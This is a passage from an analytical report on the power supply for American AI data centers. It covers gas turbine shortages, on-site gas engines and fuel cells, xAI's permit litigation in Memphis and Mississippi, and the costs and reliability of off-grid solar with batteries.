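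New entrants can add some capacity. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, has returned to the American market for new power plants after more than three decades. Modern Power Systems' *Ansaldo returns to US market with Texas gas turbine order* reports that it will supply eight turbines for a data center project in Texas, with the first deliveries in 2027. At about 80 MW each, they total around 0.6 GW. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) treats the order as a sign that the equipment shortage is bringing in more suppliers. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea may matter more, since ServerNews reports that it has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American gas turbine orders. But if the newcomers buy blades and forgings from the same foundries as the large manufacturers, some of their output will come at the expense of those manufacturers.

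Manufacturers' confidence that demand will last could make the biggest difference to how fast they expand their factories. In November 2026, Siemens Energy executives told analysts that high demand for gas turbines could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). They didn't expect the American midterm elections to slow data center orders much, and they cited long-term growth in other industries. Strazik said in July that customers were already discussing deliveries in 2032 and later.

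These executives sell turbines, so they have an interest in sounding confident. Wood Mackenzie expected orders to peak in 2026, and GE Vernova's slower third quarter is consistent with that. A peak in orders would not reduce deliveries for several years, because the factories have long backlogs. But it could persuade manufacturers to stop expanding at 30 GW or its equivalent, which would affect AI companies in the 2030s.

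### Gas wells and pipelines

New turbines also add to gas demand. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant at full output burns about 0.15 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and a plant without the steam equipment burns roughly 50% more. If American data centers get 20 GW of combined-cycle plants a year and run them at 80% of full output, each year's new plants would add 2.4 billion cubic feet a day to demand. After six years, the increase would be over 14 billion cubic feet a day, or about 13% of current American production.

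Drilling companies have managed comparable growth before. American gas production rose from about 50 billion cubic feet a day in 2005 to over 100 billion in 2025, an average increase of more than 2.5 billion cubic feet a day each year. But exporters of liquefied natural gas also want more gas, and if demand from both exporters and data centers grows quickly, the price will probably rise, which AI companies can tolerate more easily than households and factories can.

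Pipelines are a bigger problem in some places. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to Virginia, received its main federal approval in 2017 and opened in 2024 after years of lawsuits. It carries up to 2 billion cubic feet a day, enough for about 13 GW of combined-cycle plants. Texas has plenty of gas, and a pipeline that stays inside the state doesn't need the same federal approval. A pipeline shortage is therefore more likely to move data centers toward the gas fields than to stop their construction nationwide.

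### What a full order book limits

A sold-out order book limits how many turbines buyers can add each year, but the total keeps rising because turbines last for decades. If new gas plants support another 25 GW of American data centers every year, percentage growth slows over time, as in the earlier examples of constant additions.

A developer that hasn't reserved a turbine and decides in December 2026 to build a large gas plant will probably wait until 2031 or later for a new one from GE Vernova or Mitsubishi, unless it can buy someone else's slot. Across the industry, buyers can do almost nothing now to add many heavy-duty turbines before 2029. Their orders over the next two or three years will have more influence on whether manufacturers build 80 GW or 120 GW a year in the early 2030s.

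## Generating power at the data center

Developers who can't get a large turbine or a grid connection in time can buy smaller generators and install them beside their computers. Most would rather use the grid, which is cheaper and more reliable, but Cleanview reports that a connection in Virginia's main data center cluster can take seven years. In Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), BloombergNEF analyst Musfika Mishi named speed as the biggest reason for on-site power.

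One of the three ways developers use on-site plants is as a bridge. A bridge plant runs until the data center is connected to the grid, and then becomes a backup or moves elsewhere. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 and plans to connect it to the grid later, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Meta's site in El Paso will run on 813 small gas engines for its first five years.

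Other plants are permanent but keep a grid link. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generators and a 250 MW grid connection. The generators normally carry the whole load. If they all failed, the site would have to cut its use by 750 MW.

A fully off-grid site has no grid connection. Examples are two planned campuses, one in Utah with 4 GW of Caterpillar engines and one in West Virginia with 2 GW. Some developers expect to have full power 99% to 99.9% of the time while running off-grid, which would leave them short for 9 to 88 hours a year. They expect a grid connection to cut those hours by about 90%.

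Whether a data center's on-site plant is temporary or permanent affects how much power AI can get in the 2030s. A temporary "bridge" plant lets a data center open early, but the grid has to supply the whole load once the plant shuts down. A permanent plant keeps most of that load off the grid.

### Jet engines, piston engines, fuel cells and boilers

Aircraft-derived turbines (aeroderivatives) are jet engines adapted to drive generators. They are light enough to deliver quickly, and GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer-mounted model in 14 days. New ones have become hard to get. Holbrook and colleagues report that turbine makers' first open delivery slots are after 2030, and that one buyer paid 16% above the contract price for someone else's slot, or 46% above it with all costs included. ProEnergy, an American company, instead rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s into 50 MW generators.

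Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders to push pistons, as a car engine does. Each one is small, so a large site needs hundreds. But utilities buy few of them, so data centers face less competition for orders. The West Virginia developer ordered its 2 GW of engines in January 2026 for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction across a ceramic plate, without burning it. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered. Fuel cells emit very little nitrogen oxide, the pollutant that most often complicates an air permit. Oracle's partners planned gas turbines for Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico, but switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells after local opposition, cutting expected nitrogen oxide emissions by 92%.

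Some developers are going back to steam turbines, an older technology, according to *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026). A packaged boiler, which leaves the factory largely assembled, burns gas to make the steam that drives the turbine. Steam is far cooler than the gas inside a modern gas turbine, so steam turbine blades are easier to make. However, a small steam plant burns about twice as much gas as a combined-cycle plant to generate the same amount of electricity.

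| | Unit size | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt | Efficiency | Yearly production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbines | 30–115 MW | After 2030 from the main makers; 2027 from Boom Supersonic | About $1,000 (Boom, turbines only) | 36–40% | Boom aims for 4 GW by 2030 |
| Reciprocating engines | 0.5–20 MW | 8–19 months in the West Virginia order | About $2,000 (complete plant) | About 42% | INNIO: 3.5 GW in 2025, about 10 GW by 2030 |
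| Fuel cells | About 0.3 MW | Under a year in a 2026 order | About $2,900 | About 55% | Bloom: 1 GW, rising to 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Boilers with steam turbines | Tens of MW | Shorter than for gas turbines | No figure | About 30% | No figure |

The costs are not fully comparable. The engine figure is the earlier general estimate for on-site plants. The fuel cell figure assumes that American Electric Power's $2.65 billion order was for the 900 MW of fuel cells planned at a Wyoming site, which the companies haven't confirmed. The efficiencies are typical values, consistent with the emissions that the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) calculated for the first three types in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*.

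Caterpillar, the largest supplier in Cleanview's survey, is also raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. These production figures cover all customers, so data centers will get only part of the total.

### How many spares a 1 GW site needs

Without the grid as backup, a site has to keep running when some of its generators are broken or under maintenance. Suppose the site needs 1,000 MW, each generator works 95% of the time, and breakdowns are independent. The owner wants full power 99.93% of the time, the average availability of the US grid according to Holbrook and colleagues. That allows about six hours of shortage a year.

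With 35 MW turbines, 29 units would cover the load if none ever failed. If the owner installs *n* units, the site has full power whenever no more than *n* − 29 are out of service:

chance of full power = P(units out ≤ *n* − 29), where the number out follows a binomial distribution with *n* units and a 5% chance for each

For 35 units the chance is 99.85%, and for 36 it is 99.97%. The owner therefore needs seven spares. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

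| Unit size | Units needed to cover 1,000 MW | Units to install | Total installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW heavy-duty turbine | 3 | 6 | 2,400 MW |
| 35 MW aircraft-derived turbine | 29 | 36 | 1,260 MW |
| 4 MW engine | 250 | 277 | 1,108 MW |

Small units need much less spare capacity, which helps explain why only one of the projects Cleanview reviewed would use heavy-duty turbines on site. The amount of spare capacity needed depends heavily on how often the machines break down. If each 35 MW turbine works only 90% of the time, the site needs 40 of them, or 1,400 MW. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes veteran energy developers who think companies have not yet solved key engineering problems of running data centers off-grid.

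Real projects install even more. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and a plan for 2.58 GW of engines. Project Jupiter plans 2.45 GW of fuel cells for 1.3 GW of computing. Both plans include around 1.85 GW of generators per gigawatt of computing. Cooling and other overheads explain some of the extra capacity, and the rest presumably allows for hot weather, sudden changes in load and a more cautious estimate of breakdowns. At about $2 billion per gigawatt, 1.85 GW of generators would cost $3.7 billion. The site also needs batteries and switchgear, so this is reasonably close to the $5 billion that Holbrook and colleagues estimate for a plant serving 1 GW of computing.

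Spare generators don't help if a site's only gas pipeline fails, because every unit stops at once, so some sites need a second pipeline or stored fuel. AI training also makes the load rise and fall faster than turbines can follow, so developers add batteries to smooth it. Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, says the batteries at its data center projects average half the power capacity of the gas generators.

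An AI company can also accept lower reliability. If one more turbine fails than the backups can cover, the site loses only about 35 MW and can switch off a few percent of its chips. Training can resume from saved progress after an interruption, but an outage at a data center that serves customers takes the product offline.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, made on-site gas popular. In 2024 it opened the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with 140 MW of capacity, after 122 days of work. The grid could supply very little of that at first, so xAI brought in gas generators on trailers, starting in June, and powered up its first chips by early September. The load from the chips swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to steady it. Colossus 1 later moved to grid power.

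xAI began running some of the Memphis turbines without permits. According to Ostrovsky, University of Tennessee researchers found in a 2025 analysis for *TIME* that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed the turbines. Nitrogen dioxide can aggravate respiratory diseases. A before-and-after comparison can't completely rule out weather or traffic as a cause, but large gas turbines without pollution controls are an obvious source of it.

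For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines wouldn't need permits, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. xAI installed 27 between August and December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant there with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

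The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce federal pollution rules. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's estimate that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. xAI kept adding turbines, and court filings showed 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at over 5,000 tons a year. Both emissions figures are allegations about what the plant emits or could emit, whereas the Memphis study looked at pollution in the air.

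The US Justice Department and Mississippi's governor took xAI's side in June, as Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) describes. On October 19, the court refused the department's request to end the case. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources", and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind a federal court. The case will continue.

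The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the original 27 turbines counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion a year. At the ratio of 1.85, those turbines could power about 270 MW of computing, which might rent for around $3 billion a year. So fines alone might not stop a company in a hurry. In May the NAACP also asked for a court order to shut down the turbines, which would be a much greater threat.

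### Announced plants and running plants

Developers have announced far more on-site generation than they have built.

| Count | Date | Planned | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, worldwide | March 2026 | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Cleanview, US | June 2026 | 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Global Energy Monitor, US | Mid-2026 | 189 GW | No figure | No figure |
| Cleanview, US | October 2026 | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
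| BloombergNEF, US | November 2026 | 165 GW | No figure | No figure |

The 181 GW in the last row is a worldwide total from EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). According to the article, BloombergNEF does not present it as a forecast. In Cleanview's October count, only about 4% of the planned capacity was running.

Construction has clearly sped up since the summer, though probably by less than the table suggests. Cleanview's figures for plants under construction rise 14-fold between June and October, but *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026), by Cleanview's founder, reports that this capacity had roughly quadrupled and that operating capacity had nearly doubled. Cleanview also changed how it tracks plants, so the October count probably includes some that the June count missed. Even so, 4.9 GW is well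 above the 2.8 to 3.2 GW that Cleanview had expected by the end of 2026.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for off-grid and other on-site AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of the year. This is consistent with Cleanview's 4.9 GW, which comes to 2.6 GW when divided by 1.85.

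Ordering generating equipment doesn't guarantee a working plant. Oracle's Project Jupiter has secured its equipment, but the pipeline due to supply its gas in August 2026 still had no approved route by then, and Holbrook and colleagues expect full power only in mid-2028. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for a permit for 5.2 GW of generators but has contracted for enough gas to run only about 0.75 GW. A permit is even weaker evidence that a plant will operate, because permits can be easy to get. One developer got a Texas permit for 560 MW of fuel cells in under four weeks for a $900 fee.

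About 30% of proposed American gas plants have started operating, according to an article by Thomas quoted by Human Progress. If the same share of BloombergNEF's 165 GW were built, that would be about 50 GW, almost exactly RAND's estimate for 2030. The match may be a coincidence, because the 30% figure is for ordinary power plants and counts them however long they took to start operating. At 1.85 GW of generators per GW of computing, 50 GW of generators would support about 27 GW of computing.

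### Do these plants add to total supply?

On-site plants would do little for AI's growth in the 2030s if they only took parts, fuel and workers away from larger plants. Reciprocating engines seem mostly to add to the total supply. They don't need the single-crystal blades that limit gas turbine production, and their makers are expanding faster than the large turbine companies. If INNIO, Bloom and Boom all meet their targets, they will make at least 11.5 GW more generating capacity a year than they do now, not counting Caterpillar. That could support about 6 GW of computing a year if data centers bought all of it. Boom's 4 GW is the least certain part, since the company hasn't delivered its first generator yet.

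Aircraft-derived turbines compete more with large turbines for parts, because the same few foundries cast the blades for both. Rebuilding old jet engines avoids some of this competition, but airlines retire a limited number of engines each year.

All on-site plants need transformers and switchgear, as do the data centers. The competition for workers depends on the technology. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Reciprocating engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, whom the developer also needs for the data center. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Building more of each plant in a factory can cut licensed electricians' on-site work by about 85%.

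On-site engines burn about 45% more gas than a large combined-cycle plant for the same electricity, and small turbines burn 50–70% more. But the total is manageable. If 27 GW of computing ran on such machines at 71% of capacity, it would need about 5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a little under 5% of American production. As with large plants, delivering the gas by pipeline is likely to be harder than producing it.

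The 75 GW of orders could support about 40 GW of computing. Completing them evenly over five years would add 8 GW of computing a year, slightly more than utilities' record for new grid connections. Some of the projects will fail, and some may be outside the United States, but on-site generation looks large enough to ease a shortage around 2030. It would contribute less to growth later in the 2030s if most of the plants only supply power until their sites move to the grid.

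### Cost, emissions and lock-in

*The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026), published by the clean energy organization RMI, argues that the grid is cleaner and more affordable than on-site gas. Developers mostly accept that their own power costs more but say the difference hardly matters, and a rough calculation supports them. If owning a $5 billion plant costs 10% of its price each year, that is $0.5 billion a year. In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW data center uses 7.1 billion kWh a year, so owning the plant costs 7 cents per kWh. Adding perhaps 3.5 cents for fuel and 1.5 cents for maintenance gives 12 cents, compared with 8.3 cents from the grid. The difference is about $0.26 billion a year, or 3% of the data center's total cost.

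A bridge plant is a riskier purchase. A developer that sells the plant for half price after a few years loses $2.5 billion plus interest. On the earlier estimate of $1.5–3.5 billion in yearly profit from renting out chips, the purchase is worthwhile if it gets the data center running two years early, but might not be if it saves only one year.

The climate objection is harder to answer. Hausfather estimates that small turbines and engines cause 705–740 kg of greenhouse gas emissions per megawatt-hour, including methane leaks, which is 63–80% more than average US grid power. Fuel cells cause 7–10% more. Developers have named their equipment for only about 30% of planned capacity, and turbines and engines make up about 80% of that portion.

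Estimates of the national effect seem to conflict. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, calculated that 126 GW of planned plants would emit 318 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. BloombergNEF estimates that all the announced American plants would emit 345 million tons, but describes the increase as 10% of the power sector's emissions. BloombergNEF may be counting only the emissions beyond those from running the same data centers on grid power. If on-site plants emit 70% more than the grid for the same electricity, the difference is 142 million tons, about 10% of the sector's 1,485 million tons in 2025. If only 30% of the plants open, both figures shrink proportionally.

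Amazon and Microsoft, which both back large gas plants in West Texas, told Bloomberg that their climate goals haven't changed. Amazon said it was considering solar power and batteries for its site. Other developers describe their gas plants as temporary or promise to add nuclear and renewable power later. Project Jupiter, for example, has committed to 500 MW of renewables by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032. But Cleanview found that developers almost always build the gas plants first.

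BloombergNEF warns that owners may keep running a bridge plant after the data center connects to the grid, because they have already paid for it. Mishi calls this "fossil fuel lock-in". By the cost figures above, a plant that is already built can make power for about 5 cents per kWh in fuel and maintenance, less than the 8.3 cents for grid power, so its owner has a good financial reason to keep it running unless the price of gas rises a lot or a regulator intervenes. Keeping these plants running would leave more grid power for other customers in the 2030s.

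## Solar power with batteries

Solar with batteries could become the fastest-growing source of power for AI after 2030, although very few data centers run on their own solar farms today. Solar panels and batteries are small, mass-produced parts, and the industry that makes them can expand quickly. It is much larger than the small group of companies that make the turbines, engines or fuel cells most on-site gas plants need. Crews can build a solar plant within about two years because they repeat the same simple work thousands of times.

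### How much the world makes and builds

American developers planned to add 86 GW of capacity in 2026, 79% of it solar and batteries, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The trade publication PV Tech breaks this down into 43.4 GW of solar (60% more than in 2025), 24.3 GW of batteries and 6.3 GW of gas plants, with wind making up most of the rest. By July, S&P Global (2026) expected 51.2 GW of solar and 25.7 GW of storage. At a capacity factor of 25%, the two solar estimates imply an average output of 11 to 13 GW.

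US battery owners added 8.3 GW in the first half of 2026 and planned another 14 GW in the second half and 26 GW in 2027, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). The amount of energy the batteries can hold, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh), matters more for getting through a night. The United States installed 57.6 GWh in 2025, according to SEIA (2026), the solar industry's trade association.

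The world's factories can make well over 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, and buyers installed roughly 600 to 700 GW in 2025. BloombergNEF expects the world to build less new solar in 2026 than in 2025, which would be the first annual decline. One of its analysts told PV Tech that many grids now have more midday solar power than they can use. Off-grid data centers could use panels that buyers in those markets no longer want.

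Battery factories have less spare capacity. China can make 557 GWh of cells for stationary batteries a year, about double world demand in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*. But BloombergNEF expects the world to add 158 GW of storage in 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF forecasts 158GW of global energy storage deployments in 2026*, up from its forecast of 92 GW (247 GWh) for 2025. If the batteries added in 2026 store as many hours of power as those forecast for 2025, they will total about 420 GWh, or three quarters of what China can make in a year.

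### Powering a steady gigawatt

A data center that draws 1 GW day and night uses 24 GWh a day. One gigawatt of solar panels produces 4.8 GWh a day at a capacity factor of 20%, or 6 GWh at 25%, so the site needs

24 GWh ÷ 4.8 to 6 GWh per GW = 4 to 5 GW of panels

The panels can carry the whole load for perhaps six to eight hours a day. Batteries have to cover the other 16 to 18 hours, so a 1 GW site needs 16 to 18 GWh of storage. Batteries lose 10–15% of the energy that passes through them, so 4 to 5 GW of panels is a minimum.

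American solar farms finished in 2024 cost an average of $1.61 per watt, and under $1.50 in Texas, according to PV Tech's *US utility PV up 56% in 2024*. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) uses $1.12 per watt for a West Texas plant opening in 2028. S&P's battery price works out to $210 per kWh of storage. The world average for a complete battery system was $117 per kWh in 2025, down 31% from 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025).

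| For a steady 1 GW | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 4 GW at $1.12 per watt: $4.5 billion | 5 GW at $1.61 per watt: $8.1 billion |
| Batteries | 16 GWh at $117 per kWh: $1.9 billion | 18 GWh at $210 per kWh: $3.8 billion |
| Total | About $6 billion | About $12 billion |
| Land | 26 square miles | 33 square miles |

The land figures assume 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, the value used in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). They are probably too low, because developers usually install about 1.3 MW of panels for each megawatt a solar farm can deliver. Including the extra panels gives 34 to 42 square miles. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW design with 19.7 square miles of solar farms, or 39 square miles for a gigawatt. For comparison,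 Manhattan covers 22.8 square miles.

A middle estimate for Texas is 4.5 GW of panels at $1.50 per watt and 17 GWh of batteries at $210 per kWh, for a total of $10.3 billion. That is twice the price of an on-site gas plant, but solar needs no fuel. If the owner pays 10% of the price each year, as in the earlier gas example, the power costs about 12 cents per kWh before maintenance. Power from the on-site gas plant also cost 12 cents per kWh, including fuel.

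S&P's own example gives a similar cost, 13 cents per kWh, for a solar plant with 2.7 GW of panels and 9 GWh of batteries, sized for a 627 MW data center in West Texas. S&P puts gas at only 6.1 cents, but that is for a single large combined-cycle plant with no spare, which would be out of service up to 9% of the time. Neither S&P's solar plant nor the one in the table could run a data center through several cloudy days.

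### Why the last few hours cost the most

Suppose thick cloud cuts the output of the middle-estimate plant to 40% of normal for five days. The panels supply 9.6 GWh a day instead of 24, so the site is short by 14.4 GWh a day, or 72 GWh over the five days. The owner could buy more equipment or switch off some of the chips.

| Response | What it takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More batteries | 72 GWh | $15 billion |
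| More panels | 6.75 GW | $10 billion |
| Gas backup | 1 GW of generators | $2 billion, plus $2.5 million of fuel each time |
| Switch off chips | Nothing | $90 million of lost rental income each time |

The last row assumes that a gigawatt of chips earns $11 billion a year. Extra panels cost about $1 billion a year to own, so they would have to prevent eleven such stretches a year to be worth buying for this purpose alone. Gas backup costs about $0.2 billion a year and pays for itself if it prevents more than two. This is why most designs include some gas generators, and why an AI company might sensibly let its chips idle in the worst weather.

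Solar output also falls in winter. If December output is a third below the yearly average, the plant is short by 8 GWh every day, or about 240 GWh over the month. Batteries to store that much summer power would cost $50 billion, while 50% more panels would cost only $3.4 billion. Off-grid designs therefore have far more panels than they need in summer and waste much of the summer output.

*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing the surplus as hydrogen in underground salt caverns, and estimates that this would save a 1 GW data center $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. That is nearly 13 cents for every kWh the site uses, more than the full price of grid power, which indicates how expensive it is to get fully reliable electricity from panels and batteries. However, only some regions have salt deposits suitable for storing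 hydrogen.

### What the studies found

The idea became popular through a 2024 study by Kyle Baranko and four colleagues from the energy companies Paces and Scale Microgrids and the payments company Stripe. They modeled thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and gas generators for off-grid data centers that could tolerate some interruptions. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, their summary in North American Clean Energy, estimates that a system getting 44% of its energy from solar costs about the same as gas alone. A 90% solar system costs $23 more per megawatt-hour, or about $0.2 billion a year for a steady gigawatt. They thought developers could build one in as little as 12 to 18 months and found room for over 1,200 GW of data centers in the Southwest.

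Newkirk and colleagues simulated every hour of a typical weather year at 4,317 locations across the United States. They found the cheapest mix of panels and batteries that could power 100,000 GPUs, with a peak load of about 131 MW, in at least 99% of hours without gas backup. In West Texas, the power cost 33 cents per kWh with conventional equipment and 27 cents with an all-DC design. Panels, batteries and chips all run on direct current, so this design avoids converting power to alternating current and back. Some of the equipment it needs is not yet sold at scale.

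| Design | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baranko and colleagues, Southwest | 44% of energy from solar, the rest from gas | About the same as gas alone |
| Baranko and colleagues, Southwest | 90% of energy from solar, the rest from gas | 2.3 cents per kWh more than gas alone |
| S&P Global, West Texas | Average days, no gas | 13 cents per kWh |
| Newkirk and colleagues, West Texas | 99% of hours, no gas | 27–33 cents per kWh |

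Bad weather probably explains most of the jump between the last two rows, though equipment prices and financing assumptions explain some of it. Newkirk and colleagues found that cost depends much more on the worst five days of the year than on total sunshine. A site in western Colorado and a foggy site in Northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but solar power costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

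In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW data center, raising the power price from 8.3 cents to 27–33 cents per kWh would increase the total yearly cost by 16–21%. Even 33 cents is within the range of 30–58 cents per kWh that a chip rental company could pay and still break even.

Newkirk and colleagues then estimated the value of starting sooner. They assumed that a solar plant takes two years to build and a gas turbine plant about four, while a grid connection takes two and a half to five years depending on the state. They valued each hour of delay at $2.40 per GPU, the going rental price. A GPU and its cooling use about 1 kWh in an hour, so the computing is worth roughly nine times as much as the solar power that runs it. On these assumptions, all-DC solar is the cheapest choice at 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants take only three years.

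The same reasoning helps determine how reliable the power supply should be. Going from 90% to 99% of hours allows 10% more computing, worth about 20 cents per kWh, and the extra equipment costs less than that in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about 2 cents per kWh, and the extra equipment costs more than that in every location.

The 85% figure is probably too favorable to solar, because it counts the full rental price of chips as a loss. A company that waits to buy chips until the power is ready loses only the profit, which on the earlier estimates is 15–29% of revenue, or $0.36 to $0.70 per GPU-hour. At the median location, solar beats waiting for the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth at least $1.61. The comparison also leaves out gas engines, which are solar's main competitor when power is needed quickly. One West Virginia developer could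 order them for delivery in 8 to 19 months. On the other hand, buyers have recently paid about four times the ordinary price for computing at short notice, and the study's grid prices leave out the cost of upgrading the lines.

*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine on-site technologies with grid power and concluded that "nothing beats the wire". Even for combined-cycle gas, the cost estimate rose from $47 to about $114 per megawatt-hour once it included everything a complete site needs. This is an argument against all on-site power, but it matters little to a company that can't get a grid connection.

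In Europe, where winters are darker, wind can supply part of the power. *Technoeconomic Feasibility of Wind and Solar Generation for Off-Grid Hyperscale Data Centres* modeled wind, solar, batteries and gas backup in five cities, including London and Frankfurt, and found that off-grid power could lower costs and emissions.

### What companies have built and ordered

Despite these results, BloombergNEF found in November 2026 that renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power. It says this is because they need more land and operators can't turn them up on demand. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, similarly found that gas makes up over 80% of about 130 GW of on-site power planned for American data centers.

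The existing off-grid solar sites are small. By August 2025, Crusoe, which rents out AI chips, had started up one with the battery recycler Redwood Materials, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, though Reinhardt, who works for a company developing the idea, knew of none that month. The startup Voxel Energy says on the website of its investor Y Combinator that its prototype is running off-grid, with backup generators. Nobody has shown that the approach works at hundreds of megawatts. Reinhardt estimates that a 500 MW site would need about 5 million panels, and the software to coordinate so much equipment did not exist in 2025.

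Larger projects usually combine renewables with other power:

- Ojha (2026), in *Google, Intersect launch 1GW-plus clean energy-backed data centre project in Texas*, describes a joint data center and energy complex that Google and the renewable energy developer Intersect launched in June.
- Oracle asked for proposals for 2 GW of solar, wind and other renewables for its New Mexico data centers, as Norman (2026), in *Oracle seeks 2GW of renewables for New Mexico data centre complex*, reports. That is twice what Project Jupiter had promised by 2032, but 2 GW would average only about 0.5 to 0.7 GW.
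- Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of storage contracts in March 2026 to help a utility serve another Oracle data center, according to S&P Global.
- A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla battery units at xAI's Memphis site, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. At about 4 MWh each, they would carry a 1 GW load for roughly three hours.

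Hyperscalers buy much more solar power through the grid. They signed contracts for over 40 GW in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These contracts pay for new solar farms, but the data centers still rely on other power plants at night.

Supporters of renewables think their low share of on-site power will rise. Allsup (2026) reports in *Building clean power for data centers in a gas-obsessed market* that developers see the market slowly turning back toward them. Researchers at Georgetown and Duke want companies to consider batteries before gas plants, according to Canary Media's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers' first choice*. Few expect a quick change. When the UN secretary-general called for all data centers to use renewable energy by 2030, Cleanview founder Michael Thomas said there was "no way" to do it, according to Axios' *UN's renewable-powered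 AI goal meets physical reality* (2026).

BloombergNEF's point about land is strongest near cities. A developer in Northern Virginia can't realistically assemble 30 or 40 square miles next to a data center. In West Texas, where 95% of the land is private, land is a negligible part of the cost, although a developer may still have to negotiate with many owners. The scale would be new even there, since a 1 GW data center would need five or six solar projects the size of the largest one due to open in the US in 2026, which has a capacity of 837 MW.

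### Tax credits, tariffs and Chinese suppliers

For years, American solar farms could claim a federal tax credit, recently worth 30% of the cost of most large projects. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, ended the credit early. To qualify, a project had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or must open by the end of 2027. A plant begun in December 2026 that takes two years to build would get no credit for its panels. Projects that started in time generally have four years to finish. This encourages developers to finish as much solar as they can by 2030, and additions could dip afterward.

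Batteries keep their credit if construction starts by 2033, but their owners have to limit what they buy from China. The test is the Material Assistance Cost Ratio:

ratio = (total equipment cost − cost of equipment from prohibited foreign suppliers) / total equipment cost

For batteries, the ratio must be at least 55% if construction starts in 2026, and the minimum rises to 75% after 2029. If a $100 battery system contains $50 worth of cells from a prohibited Chinese company, its ratio is 50% and the owner loses the credit. In the third quarter of 2026, the government still hadn't issued final rules for calculating the ratio, according to SEIA's *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026).

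In the Texas example, a 30% credit is worth about $2 billion for the panels and $1.1 billion for the batteries. Losing both would raise the price of the plant from $7.2 billion to $10.3 billion. That increase could easily decide the choice between solar and gas when their costs are close, but it is under 7% of the cost of a $47 billion data center.

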